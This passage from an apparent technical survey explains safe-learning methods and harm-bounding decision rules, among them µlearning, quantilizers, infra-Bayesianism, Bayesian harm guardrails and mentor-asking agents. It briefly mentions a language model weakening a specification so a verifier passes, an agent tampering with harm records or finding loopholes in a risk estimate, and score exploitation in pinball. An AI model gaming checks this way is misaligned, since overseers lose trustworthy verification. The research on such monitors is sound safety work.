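Another update in their library inserts measured values for quantities such as the braking rate, and another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations. A third changes a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It uses recorded data and a safety property to search for linear differential equations that fit the data, then derives a controller and a proof. The proof shows that the controller is safe if the equations are right, but the only evidence for the equations is that they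 fit past observations.

### Refuting models during operation

The learning algorithm, which Fulton and Platzer call µlearning, uses both of ModelPlex's monitors for every candidate model. After each action, the agent discards the candidates whose model monitor fails on the latest change of state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then picks from the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates. The agent does not weigh candidates by their probability, so failing even one controller monitor rules an action out, however improbable that candidate is.

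Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its designers do not know how well its brakes work. They supply three candidate models, with braking rates of 4, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The corresponding stopping distances are 50, 33 and 25 metres. Until evidence rules out the model with the weakest brakes, the car must stay at least 50 metres from the obstacle, plus the distance it travels before its next decision.

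While the car is still 80 metres away, it brakes for one second. The candidate models predict that its speed will fall to 16, 14 or 12 metres per second, and the measured speed is 14. This rules out the braking rates of 4 and 8. If the car later returns to 20 metres per second, it needs only 33 metres to stop. Ruling out the rate of 8 did not shorten this distance, because the other two models already required longer stopping distances.

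A car that only coasts would never learn this, since all three models predict the same motion when it isn't braking. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version of µlearning. With a chosen probability, the agent takes an action that will refute at least one candidate model, provided the action is safe in all of them. One example is a short braking test on an open road.

They prove three theorems about this method:

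- If one of the initial candidates has a valid safety proof and models the environment accurately, every state the agent reaches is safe.
- The agent never discards this accurate model.
- Suppose that the agent has finitely many actions and uses the active version. If every state offers an action that is safe in all the candidates and exposes a given wrong one, the probability that the agent has refuted that candidate approaches 1 over time.

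The proof of safety is by induction. The accurate model's monitor passes at every step, so the model stays in the set and its controller monitor keeps restricting the agent. The accurate model therefore allows every step, and its safety theorem covers each one. The agent does not need to know which candidate is accurate.

The assumption about exposing actions is necessary, because refuting one candidate can remove the chance to refute another. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, a controller can set a variable x to 0 or 1, but only at the start. Depending on the candidate, x then stays constant, grows by 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to its own value. If x really stays constant, setting it to 0 refutes only the candidate with growth of 5 per second, because growth at a rate equal to x would also leave x at 0. Setting x to 1 would have refuted both wrong candidates, but the controller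 can't set x again.

The main experiment again used cruise control, but with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's commanded acceleration. The factor could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, µlearning never crashed, and it earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which crashed 204 times. Fulton and Platzer designed the experiment so that the candidate models included the true one, so it shows that an agent can find the right model without crashing but doesn't test what happens when that model is missing.

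### If no candidate is true

Suppose the true braking rate in the example is 3 metres per second squared, which is not on the list. The car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but under the candidate models it may come within 50 metres of the obstacle before braking. If it starts to brake there, its speed after one second is 17 metres per second, which refutes all three models. By then it is 31.5 metres from the obstacle and needs 48 metres to stop. Even if it keeps braking as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

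When no candidate models are left, the algorithm also stops restricting the agent, because every action, including full acceleration, meets the requirement of being safe in every remaining model. *Safe AI for CPS* proposes that the agent could then look for an unverified model that might still produce reasonable behaviour, but only as a last resort.

Learning with several candidate models replaces the assumption that one particular model is true with the assumption that at least one of the candidates is, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption is weaker and so more likely to hold. Observations can show that every candidate is wrong, but they cannot confirm realizability, because a candidate that matches all the observations so far may not match later ones.

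Designers can make the assumption more plausible by adding candidate models. In *Safe AI for CPS*, the true model only has to be reachable from an initial model through some sequence of updates, so nobody needs to have written it down. However, the number of models grows quickly. With five possible updates, sequences of up to three, with repeats allowed, can turn one model into as many as 156. Each additional model can also rule out actions that all the others allow. In the braking example, adding the rate of 3 would protect the car, but the car would have to keep 67 metres away until it had tested its brakes.

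Besides realizability, the safety theorem also requires that in every state, at least one action is safe in all the remaining candidate models. Each model's own proof can ensure that the model permits some action, but two models might have no permitted action in common. For example, one might require a car to brake for an obstacle while another requires it to accelerate away from a car behind.

False alarms are also more harmful in µlearning than in ModelPlex, where they only trigger an unnecessary fallback. In µlearning, a false alarm can permanently remove the true model and the protection it gave. The proof assumes that the true model's monitor never fails, but Fulton and Platzer's definition of a monitor guarantees only that a passing check is correct. Designers must separately ensure that the monitor accepts everything its model allows and that the sensor readings are right.

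This makes it harder to choose how tolerant a candidate should be. A model that allows for sensor noise and small disturbances is less likely to cause false alarms but harder to refute. For instance, braking at 6 metres per second squared never refutes the model "the brakes deliver at least 4", so the car has to keep 50 metres away forever.

A model refuted on a dry road may become true when it rains. For planned changes, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidate models between tasks. They tried this with a simulated car that crossed an intersection with another car in it and then approached a crosswalk that a pedestrian might enter. Every state in which the first task can end must be a safe starting state for the next. If the environment changes in the middle of a task, a candidate model has to include that change from the start.

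### From a list of models to a range

A list of braking rates leaves gaps, and a single proof can cover a continuous range instead. In Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, the main example is a train whose real acceleration a depends on the commanded acceleration u through

a = θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₂, a train that commands its strongest braking, −B, slows at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₂. The safety proof works for any valid bounds that leave this rate positive, so the train can tighten them as it measures its own acceleration.

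Suppose B is 8 metres per second squared, θ₁ is 0.6 and φ₂ is 0.8. The guaranteed braking rate is then 4 metres per second squared, and the train needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements later raise θ₁ to 0.8 and lower φ₂ to 0.4, the rate rises to 6 and the distance falls to about 33 metres. Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge only make the invariant more permissive, so that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

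Since the measurements are noisy, the bounds hold only with a certain probability. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the acceptable chance of error is one in a million, one measurement leaves a margin of error of about 2.4 m/s². Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces it to 0.24 m/s². Each new bound uses up part of a "safety budget", the total probability of failure that the designers accept.

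The agent may learn how to allocate this budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must make both choices without looking at the measured values. Otherwise it could test its brakes many times and keep only the most favourable result. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher selects the analyses that give the desired answer.

In this framework, a range that includes a braking rate of 3 would protect the car in the earlier example. The framework still requires realizability, meaning that the true relation must have the assumed form and the noise must follow the assumed distribution. For a track with an unknown, varying slope, Feng and colleagues also assume a limit on how quickly the slope's effect changes along the track.

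*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which the system learns unknown dynamics as it operates and a backup policy intervenes when necessary. The system models the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Feng and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such methods' guarantees are hard to validate.

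Another approach builds the set of models from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) consider environments in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed but unknown probability. They sample every action in every state and compute an interval for each probability. Their shield then permits only policies that meet a required probability of safety for all values in the intervals.

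Suppose a robot performs a turn 100 times and never slips. The simplest estimate of the probability of slipping is zero, but a 95% interval of the kind Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use extends up to 3.6%. An environment has many such probabilities, so each interval must be wider for all of them to contain the true values at once with 95% confidence. The researchers prove that if all the intervals do contain the true values, every policy the shield permits is safe with the required probability in the true environment.

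They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on intervals met the safety threshold in every environment, while shields based on single estimates often missed it when samples were few. With very little data, however, the interval method sometimes could not construct a shield.

The set can be wrong in ways that the confidence level does not cover. An outcome that has never occurred might be impossible or merely rare, so the method needs either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each one. In the experiments, the samples came from a simulator of the same environment in which the agent was tested. If a real robot's floor is more slippery than the simulated one, more simulated samples will only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

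### Learned world models with measured error

Many learning agents use a neural network as their world model, and its equations have no obvious physical meaning. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) ask when an agent can trust such a model to improve its policy. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, which means a new policy should not perform substantially worse than the old one.

A learned model can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about places the agent rarely visits. In one example, a rarely chosen action leads to a region where all rewards are negative, but the model predicts a reward of 20 there. If 0.1% of the data comes from this region, an error of 20 adds just 0.02 to the average error, but an agent that plans with the model will choose this action every time.

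Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how much the policy may change in one update. They compare the probability of each action under the new and old policies, and require the ratio to stay close to 1. Their main theorem then gives

real improvement ≥ predicted improvement − ζ

where improvement means the increase in expected return, the average sum of rewards with later rewards counting less. The modelling error ζ is

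ζ = T(L_R/γ + K·L_P)(1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ))

T is the average length of an episode, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states in situations that the old policy encounters. K reflects how strongly errors about states affect the return. D is the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, and γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step. The theorem requires that γ > 1/2 and D < 1/γ, that similar states in the model lead to similar outcomes, and that episodes eventually end.

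Suppose episodes last 100 steps, γ is 0.9 and D is 1.05. If the model predicts every next state perfectly and its reward predictions are off by 0.001 on average, ζ is about 3.2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 10, so the model would have to predict an improvement of more than 3.2 before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The limit on D also becomes strict when distant rewards matter. With γ at 0.99, an update can raise an action's probability by only about 1% of its current value.

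Delgrange and colleagues also prove that, when the errors are small, the network is likely to distinguish situations that have very different values. In a small maze, PPO, a standard algorithm, did not distinguish the ends of two corridors, although moving up brought a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, learned to distinguish them and reached a return of about 8, compared with about 4.8 for PPO.

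On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and an earlier method with similar prediction losses. The practical algorithm removes the incentive to exceed the limit on policy changes but does not strictly enforce that limit, so the theorem may not cover every update. DreamSPI, a variant that improves its policy using trajectories generated by the world model, learned useful behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

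Even when the theorem applies, it covers only average reward. A delivery robot that becomes faster but occasionally hits someone may still have a higher expected return than before. Fulton and Platzer made the same point about an earlier method of steady policy improvement, calling its notion of safety "much weaker" than theirs.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining learned models with formal verification. A foundation world model would be a reusable model of many environments that includes a measure of its own reliability. The table separates existing results from the parts of the agenda that are still proposals.

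| Component | Proved so far | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from a formal specification | Agents can learn efficiently from some logics that discount the future | Combining these logics with learned world models |
| Verification during learning | Deep SPI's bounds on expected return | A verifier that rejects risky updates and redirects exploration as the safety margin shrinks |
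| Measuring the world model's error | Bounds that assume fixed data or a fully explored environment | Bounds that stay valid as the agent's behaviour changes |
| Writing new models during operation | No guarantee yet | A language model that writes models and specifications for a verifier to check |

Delgrange illustrates the agenda with a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Under the proposal, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the model has too little data about it. This would avoid the overconfidence that Deep SPI addresses by keeping the new policy close to the old one. However, it requires error estimates that stay valid where the robot has hardly been.

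If a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new world model as a program, which a verifier would check only against the specification. A program that omits the forklifts can therefore pass. The robot would then have to discover the omission by observation, as in µlearning, possibly too late. The language model could also make the check easier to pass by weakening the specification. Delgrange acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors in the model or specification can grow as the loop repeats.

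## Decision rules that bound harm when the model is wrong or incomplete

Learning with several candidate models protects an agent only if one of the candidates is true, and observation can't confirm that. Researchers have therefore looked for decision rules that limit harm under other assumptions, some of them weaker, though every such rule needs some assumptions.

### Two worlds that look the same

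Suppose a robot has to leave an island before it floods. Two bridges lead to the mainland, and one will collapse under the robot's weight. In one possible world this is the left bridge and in another the right, but the robot's observations are identical in both until it steps onto a bridge.

A rule that always picks the same bridge destroys the robot in one of the two worlds. Choosing at random still leaves at least a one-half chance of falling in one of them, because a robot that goes left with probability p falls with probability p if the left bridge is weak and 1 − p if the right one is. As with the two tanks whose sensors gave identical readings, better reasoning about the observations would not help.

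*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that if an agent can learn only by trying actions, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that someone resets the agent after each episode. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, and a typical theorem shows that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can make a thousand bad mistakes in a million decisions and still have low average regret, so this guarantee doesn't protect an agent that a single mistake could destroy.

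Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that such traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. A guarantee therefore needs some information that distinguishes the two worlds, or an action that is safe in both. The information might come from what people usually do, known limits on how the world behaves, the plausibility of different theories, or asking someone.

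### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which might give the probability that a human would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility according to its world model, then samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it acts more like an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action.

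Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property behind Taylor's guarantee. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

This holds because the top actions have a total probability of q under D, and scaling that total up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a really does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

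expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

The world model affects only the ranking, and the inequality holds for every possible ranking, so a quantilizer with the worst possible model still causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is probably fine even though nobody has inspected it.

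If human actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most one in 10,000 per action. Over 1,000 actions this adds up to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

compared with about 0.1% for the base distribution. Over 10,000 actions the limit rises to 63%.

Even these figures depend on the assumption that the base distribution is equally safe in every situation, but the quantilizer's earlier choices may lead to situations where people's usual actions are less safe. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and people take each of them 1% of the time. They cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may make each action certain and so cause it every time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

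An engineer can avoid this multiplication by ranking whole plans instead of single actions. If the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of thousand-action plans, the risk of a disaster during the plan rises at most a hundredfold, however many steps the disaster takes. But the agent then does only about as well as the best of a hundred human plans, because it can't improve each step separately.

This loss of performance is a common objection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limits on how strongly an agent optimizes as unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict planning everywhere, including where it is harmless. Taylor addresses the objection with a second theorem, which shows that if designers know only that harm is never negative and that its average under D is small, no rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.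 A better tradeoff requires more information about which actions are harmful.

Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee requires the average damage to be small before any benefits are subtracted. If half the actions in the base distribution do a million dollars of unmeasured damage and the other half bring the same amount of unmeasured benefit, the average is zero, but a quantilizer could still end up choosing only from the damaging half.

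Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a score that the agent could exploit. In pinball, for instance, an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than agents trained only to maximize the score in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation in one task, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theorem applied. Carey notes that his quantilizers approximated the ideal rule from a limited sample of demonstrations, so they could fall short of its guarantee.

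*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behavior reflect the conditions in which people acted, and braking habits from dry roads carry a different risk on ice. A model that learns to imitate people adds its own errors. If people would never take some fatal action but the learned distribution gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it up to 1% of the time.

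*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for a related method that developers often use to keep a language model close to a trusted one. The method penalizes the KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that penalizing the largest such increase instead of the average results in a quantilizer. The difference matters for rare disasters. Raising one action's probability from one in a million to one in ten makes it 100,000 times as likely but gives a KL divergence of only about 1.06. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make no action more than about 2.9 times as likely.

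### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism uses a world model but allows it to be incomplete, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on the world model. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced the theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They now recommend newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

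Ordinary Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to each complete hypothesis about the world and update it on evidence to get a posterior probability. Their strongest guarantees require realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that this is implausible for an agent in the open world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses that the agent could compute with would include an exact description of the world.

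An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things open because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by its lower expectation, the worst expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it:

lower expectation of f = min over μ in the set of E_μ[f]

Here f is the reward and E_μ[f] is its average if μ is the true distribution. The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation.

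Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every pull, and an opponent may set them. The worst case is 0.3 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second. Its true expected reward is at least 0.4 per pull, because no probability in the lever's range is below the worst case.

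This resembles overapproximation in hybrid-systems verification, such as the tank model that allows for any leak. The agent doesn't need a model of how the payout probabilities change, but those probabilities must stay within the stated limits. If the second lever's payout probability can fall to 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 fails.

An agent that recalculates the worst case after every observation may abandon a good plan halfway. For example, a fair coin assigns an agent one of two jobs, and the agent doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B. The first job requires no decision and yields a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. In the second job, a bold action yields 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, while a cautious one yields 0.3 in both. Before the coin toss, the agent prefers the plan to act boldly if given the second job, because its worst-case expected reward is 0.3, compared with 0.15 for the cautious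 plan. If it is then assigned the second job, it switches to the cautious action, whose worst case is now 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the bold one.

Before the toss, planning to be bold is worth 0.3 in world A and 0.6 in world B, so its worst case is 0.3. Planning to be cautious is worth 0.15 in world A and 0.65 in world B, so its worst case is 0.15, and the agent plans to be bold. If the coin then assigns the second job and the agent considers only what remains, the worst case is 0.2 for boldness and 0.3 for caution, so the agent switches to caution.

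Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of the rewards in the branches that did not happen. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives the value

λE_μ[f] + b

After the toss, the offset for world B is 0.5, the average contribution of the first job. Boldness is still worth 0.3 in world A and 0.6 in world B, and the agent keeps to its plan. If the set has only one member, this procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

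The example also shows the guarantee's limits. In world B, the agent in the second job earns 0.2 when it could have earned 0.3. The guarantee covers the expected reward of the whole plan, so it bounds harm only if the reward function gives harm enough weight, and even then good outcomes in one branch can offset bad ones in another.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a choice between two levers. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also had some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents used a prior, which the researchers sometimes set badly wrong. The table shows results for agents that always took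 the action with the highest value.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, it lost about a hundred times as much reward as the Bayesian. Every agent's hypotheses included the true world, so the experiment tested how agents respond to a bad prior but not to a missing hypothesis.

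The agent handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Later work, including *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), studies how much reward such learners must lose. An incomplete description also doesn't help choose between the two bridges. If the set contains both worlds and nothing else distinguishes the bridges, the best policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees a survival chance of one half.

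### Bayesian bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail uses many theories of the world, each of which assigns a harm probability to the action.

Averaging over the theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 95% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 5% and gives it a 40% chance. The average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action, even though the risk is 40% if the second theory is true.

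The cautious version takes the highest harm probability that any sufficiently plausible theory gives. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set I_α. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(harm | theory i)

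provided that α < δ × (prior of the true theory).

The proof shows that the posterior of the true theory is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The inverse of that posterior does not grow on average as data arrive from the true world. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if it reached a hundred times the starting price. So the posterior of the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. As long as the posterior stays above α, the true theory is in I_α, and the maximum harm probability over the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

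With a prior of 10% on the true theory and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.1%, so every theory with a posterior of at least 0.1% can block an action. If the prior on the true theory is one in a billion, α must be below one in 100 billion, and almost any strange theory that the data haven't ruled out can block any action.

Bengio and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a simulated game where an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. For values in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

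The threshold also matters because the bound applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold was a 10% probability of harm per action. Over 25 actions at that level, the chance of at least one harm is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution. It uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount required. An agent's observations are rarely independent samples, because its actions influence what it sees next.

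### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds need a true theory with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. (The choice of 75% is for illustration; any bias will do.) They start out equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are

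3^(heads − tails)

The difference between the number of heads and tails keeps swinging arbitrarily far in both directions. However much data the agent sees, its posterior therefore keeps shifting nearly all its weight from one theory to the other and back, and at times the agent is almost certain of something false.

The harm bound fails along with the posterior. Suppose an action causes harm if the next toss is tails, so its true risk is 50%. With α = 0.001, the guardrail drops the theory that favours tails once there have been seven more heads than tails, which happens within the first 50 tosses about a third of the time. Under the remaining theory, the risk is 25%, half its true value.

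If the observations are independent, the posterior moves towards the available theories that predict them best, measured by relative entropy. A theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about the rare ones that matter for safety. Suppose there are two inexact theories of traffic, one that includes emergency stops and one that omits them but makes each ordinary observation 1% more probable. After 1,000 ordinary observations, the odds in favour of the theory without emergency stops are about 21,000 to 1, and a guardrail with α = 0.001 has discarded the theory that would have predicted a crash. The driving simulator in the highway study, where other cars hardly ever braked hard, would produce this kind of evidence.

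A related problem arises when one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if α is small enough to keep both theories in the set and tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm.

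Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete true theory as an open problem. They suggest bounds that work with partial explanations, as when a person imagines one way a plan could go wrong without describing the whole world. Infra-Bayesianism also aims to work without a complete theory. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and the theorem doesn't cover its errors. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

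### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

A guardrail that rejects every action leaves the agent stuck, but Cohen and Hutter's agent can ask a mentor, which might be a person or a policy the designers already trust. The agent maintains a posterior over world models, takes the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of the total probability (0.95, for example), and maximizes the lowest expected reward across them.

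To decide whether to ask, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by a random margin, or if the pessimistic value of every option is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero. In a toy example where the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent does better than the mentor by learning to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

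Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior of the true world model μ. For the proof, Cohen and Hutter construct a second model, μ_E, that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior of μ_E divided by that of μ. Before E happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their posteriors. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is always among the models the agent plans for. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

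The designers don't need to define a bad event or to have thought of E. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the true model has a prior of 1% and μ_E is a thousand times less probable, a failure probability of at most 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Complicated events tend to have a smaller c_E, so the same agent may avoid a simple unprecedented disaster and still cause a complicated one.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first accident of some kind will also avoid causing the first success of comparable complexity, unless the mentor acts. The theorem covers only unprecedented events, so it gives no protection against harm that has already happened once, such as a car crash if the mentor has ever crashed a car.

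Cohen and Hutter's theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the agent's hypotheses. They argue that this assumption is harmless because the hypotheses can include every world model that a computer could in principle simulate. But nobody can then compute the posterior. Aryal and colleagues' objection concerns agents that people could build, whose hypotheses must be far simpler than the world. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will preserve the result, but their theorem does not cover such approximations.

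*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* applies the same pessimism to learned base distributions. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions it can't rule out, while a pessimistic one withholds probability until it is confident that the mentor might take the action. Staying close to the pessimistic imitator restricts an agent at least as tightly as staying close to the real mentor would. Sometimes no policy is close enough, and the agent has to ask for help.

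### Asking without a Bayesian prior

Plaut and colleagues do not use a prior over worlds. In each round of their setting, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of survival. A probability of 0.9999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives an overall chance of about 90%. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

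It needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that for any inputs x and x′,

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of using the action for x′ in x| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

with L a fixed constant. If L is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.002 apart, using the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

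This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would, because the situations can keep changing in ways that earlier answers don't cover. For their positive result, they also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. If the class is harder to learn, the inputs must also be somewhat random. Under these conditions, as the number of rounds grows, the agent's rate of asking falls to zero, and the amount by which its total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's also shrinks to zero.

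The original model leaves out the lasting effects of the agent's actions on later situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions change the state permanently. The algorithm's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow sublinearly with time.

Local generalization would fail on an island that looks the same as an earlier one but has the weak bridge on the other side. The distance between the two inputs would be zero, yet the old answer would be fatal. Adding inputs that differ between the islands, such as sensor readings of each bridge's strength, could restore the assumption. Plaut and colleagues allow any numerical description of the situation, but it must include whatever distinguishes the safe action from the fatal one.

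### What must be true for each bound

The bridges serve as a common test. In the table, the robot has no safe way to wait, and the theorem's bound holds under the conditions listed.

| Rule | What must be true | Behaviour at the bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Base actions rarely cause harm in the situations the agent reaches | If people take the weak bridge once in 1,000 crossings, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10 |
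| Infra-Bayesian agent | The world satisfies the partial description | Tosses a coin, or goes left if the description says that the left bridge can carry it |
| Bayesian guardrail | A complete theory in the set is true and has enough prior probability | Rejects both bridges, so the robot drowns |
| Pessimistic agent | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses | Asks the mentor |
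| Asking with local generalization | Similar situations have similar safe actions, and the mentor's policy is learnable | Asks, then reuses the answer wherever the bridges look the same |

The two rules that use a mentor save the robot only if the mentor knows which bridge is weak and answers before the flood arrives. The Bayesian guardrail instead needs a safe default, much as a runtime monitor needs a safe fallback action. If a system can stop safely, rejecting every doubtful action may be the best choice.

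The quantilizer's assumption is the easiest to check with data. About 3 million recorded human actions without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per action is at most one in a million, if the actions are independent and conditions stay the same. These records would not cover a disaster that takes three actions in a row, because people almost never reach the situation in which the third action is fatal.

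## Guarantees about what a software agent is permitted to do

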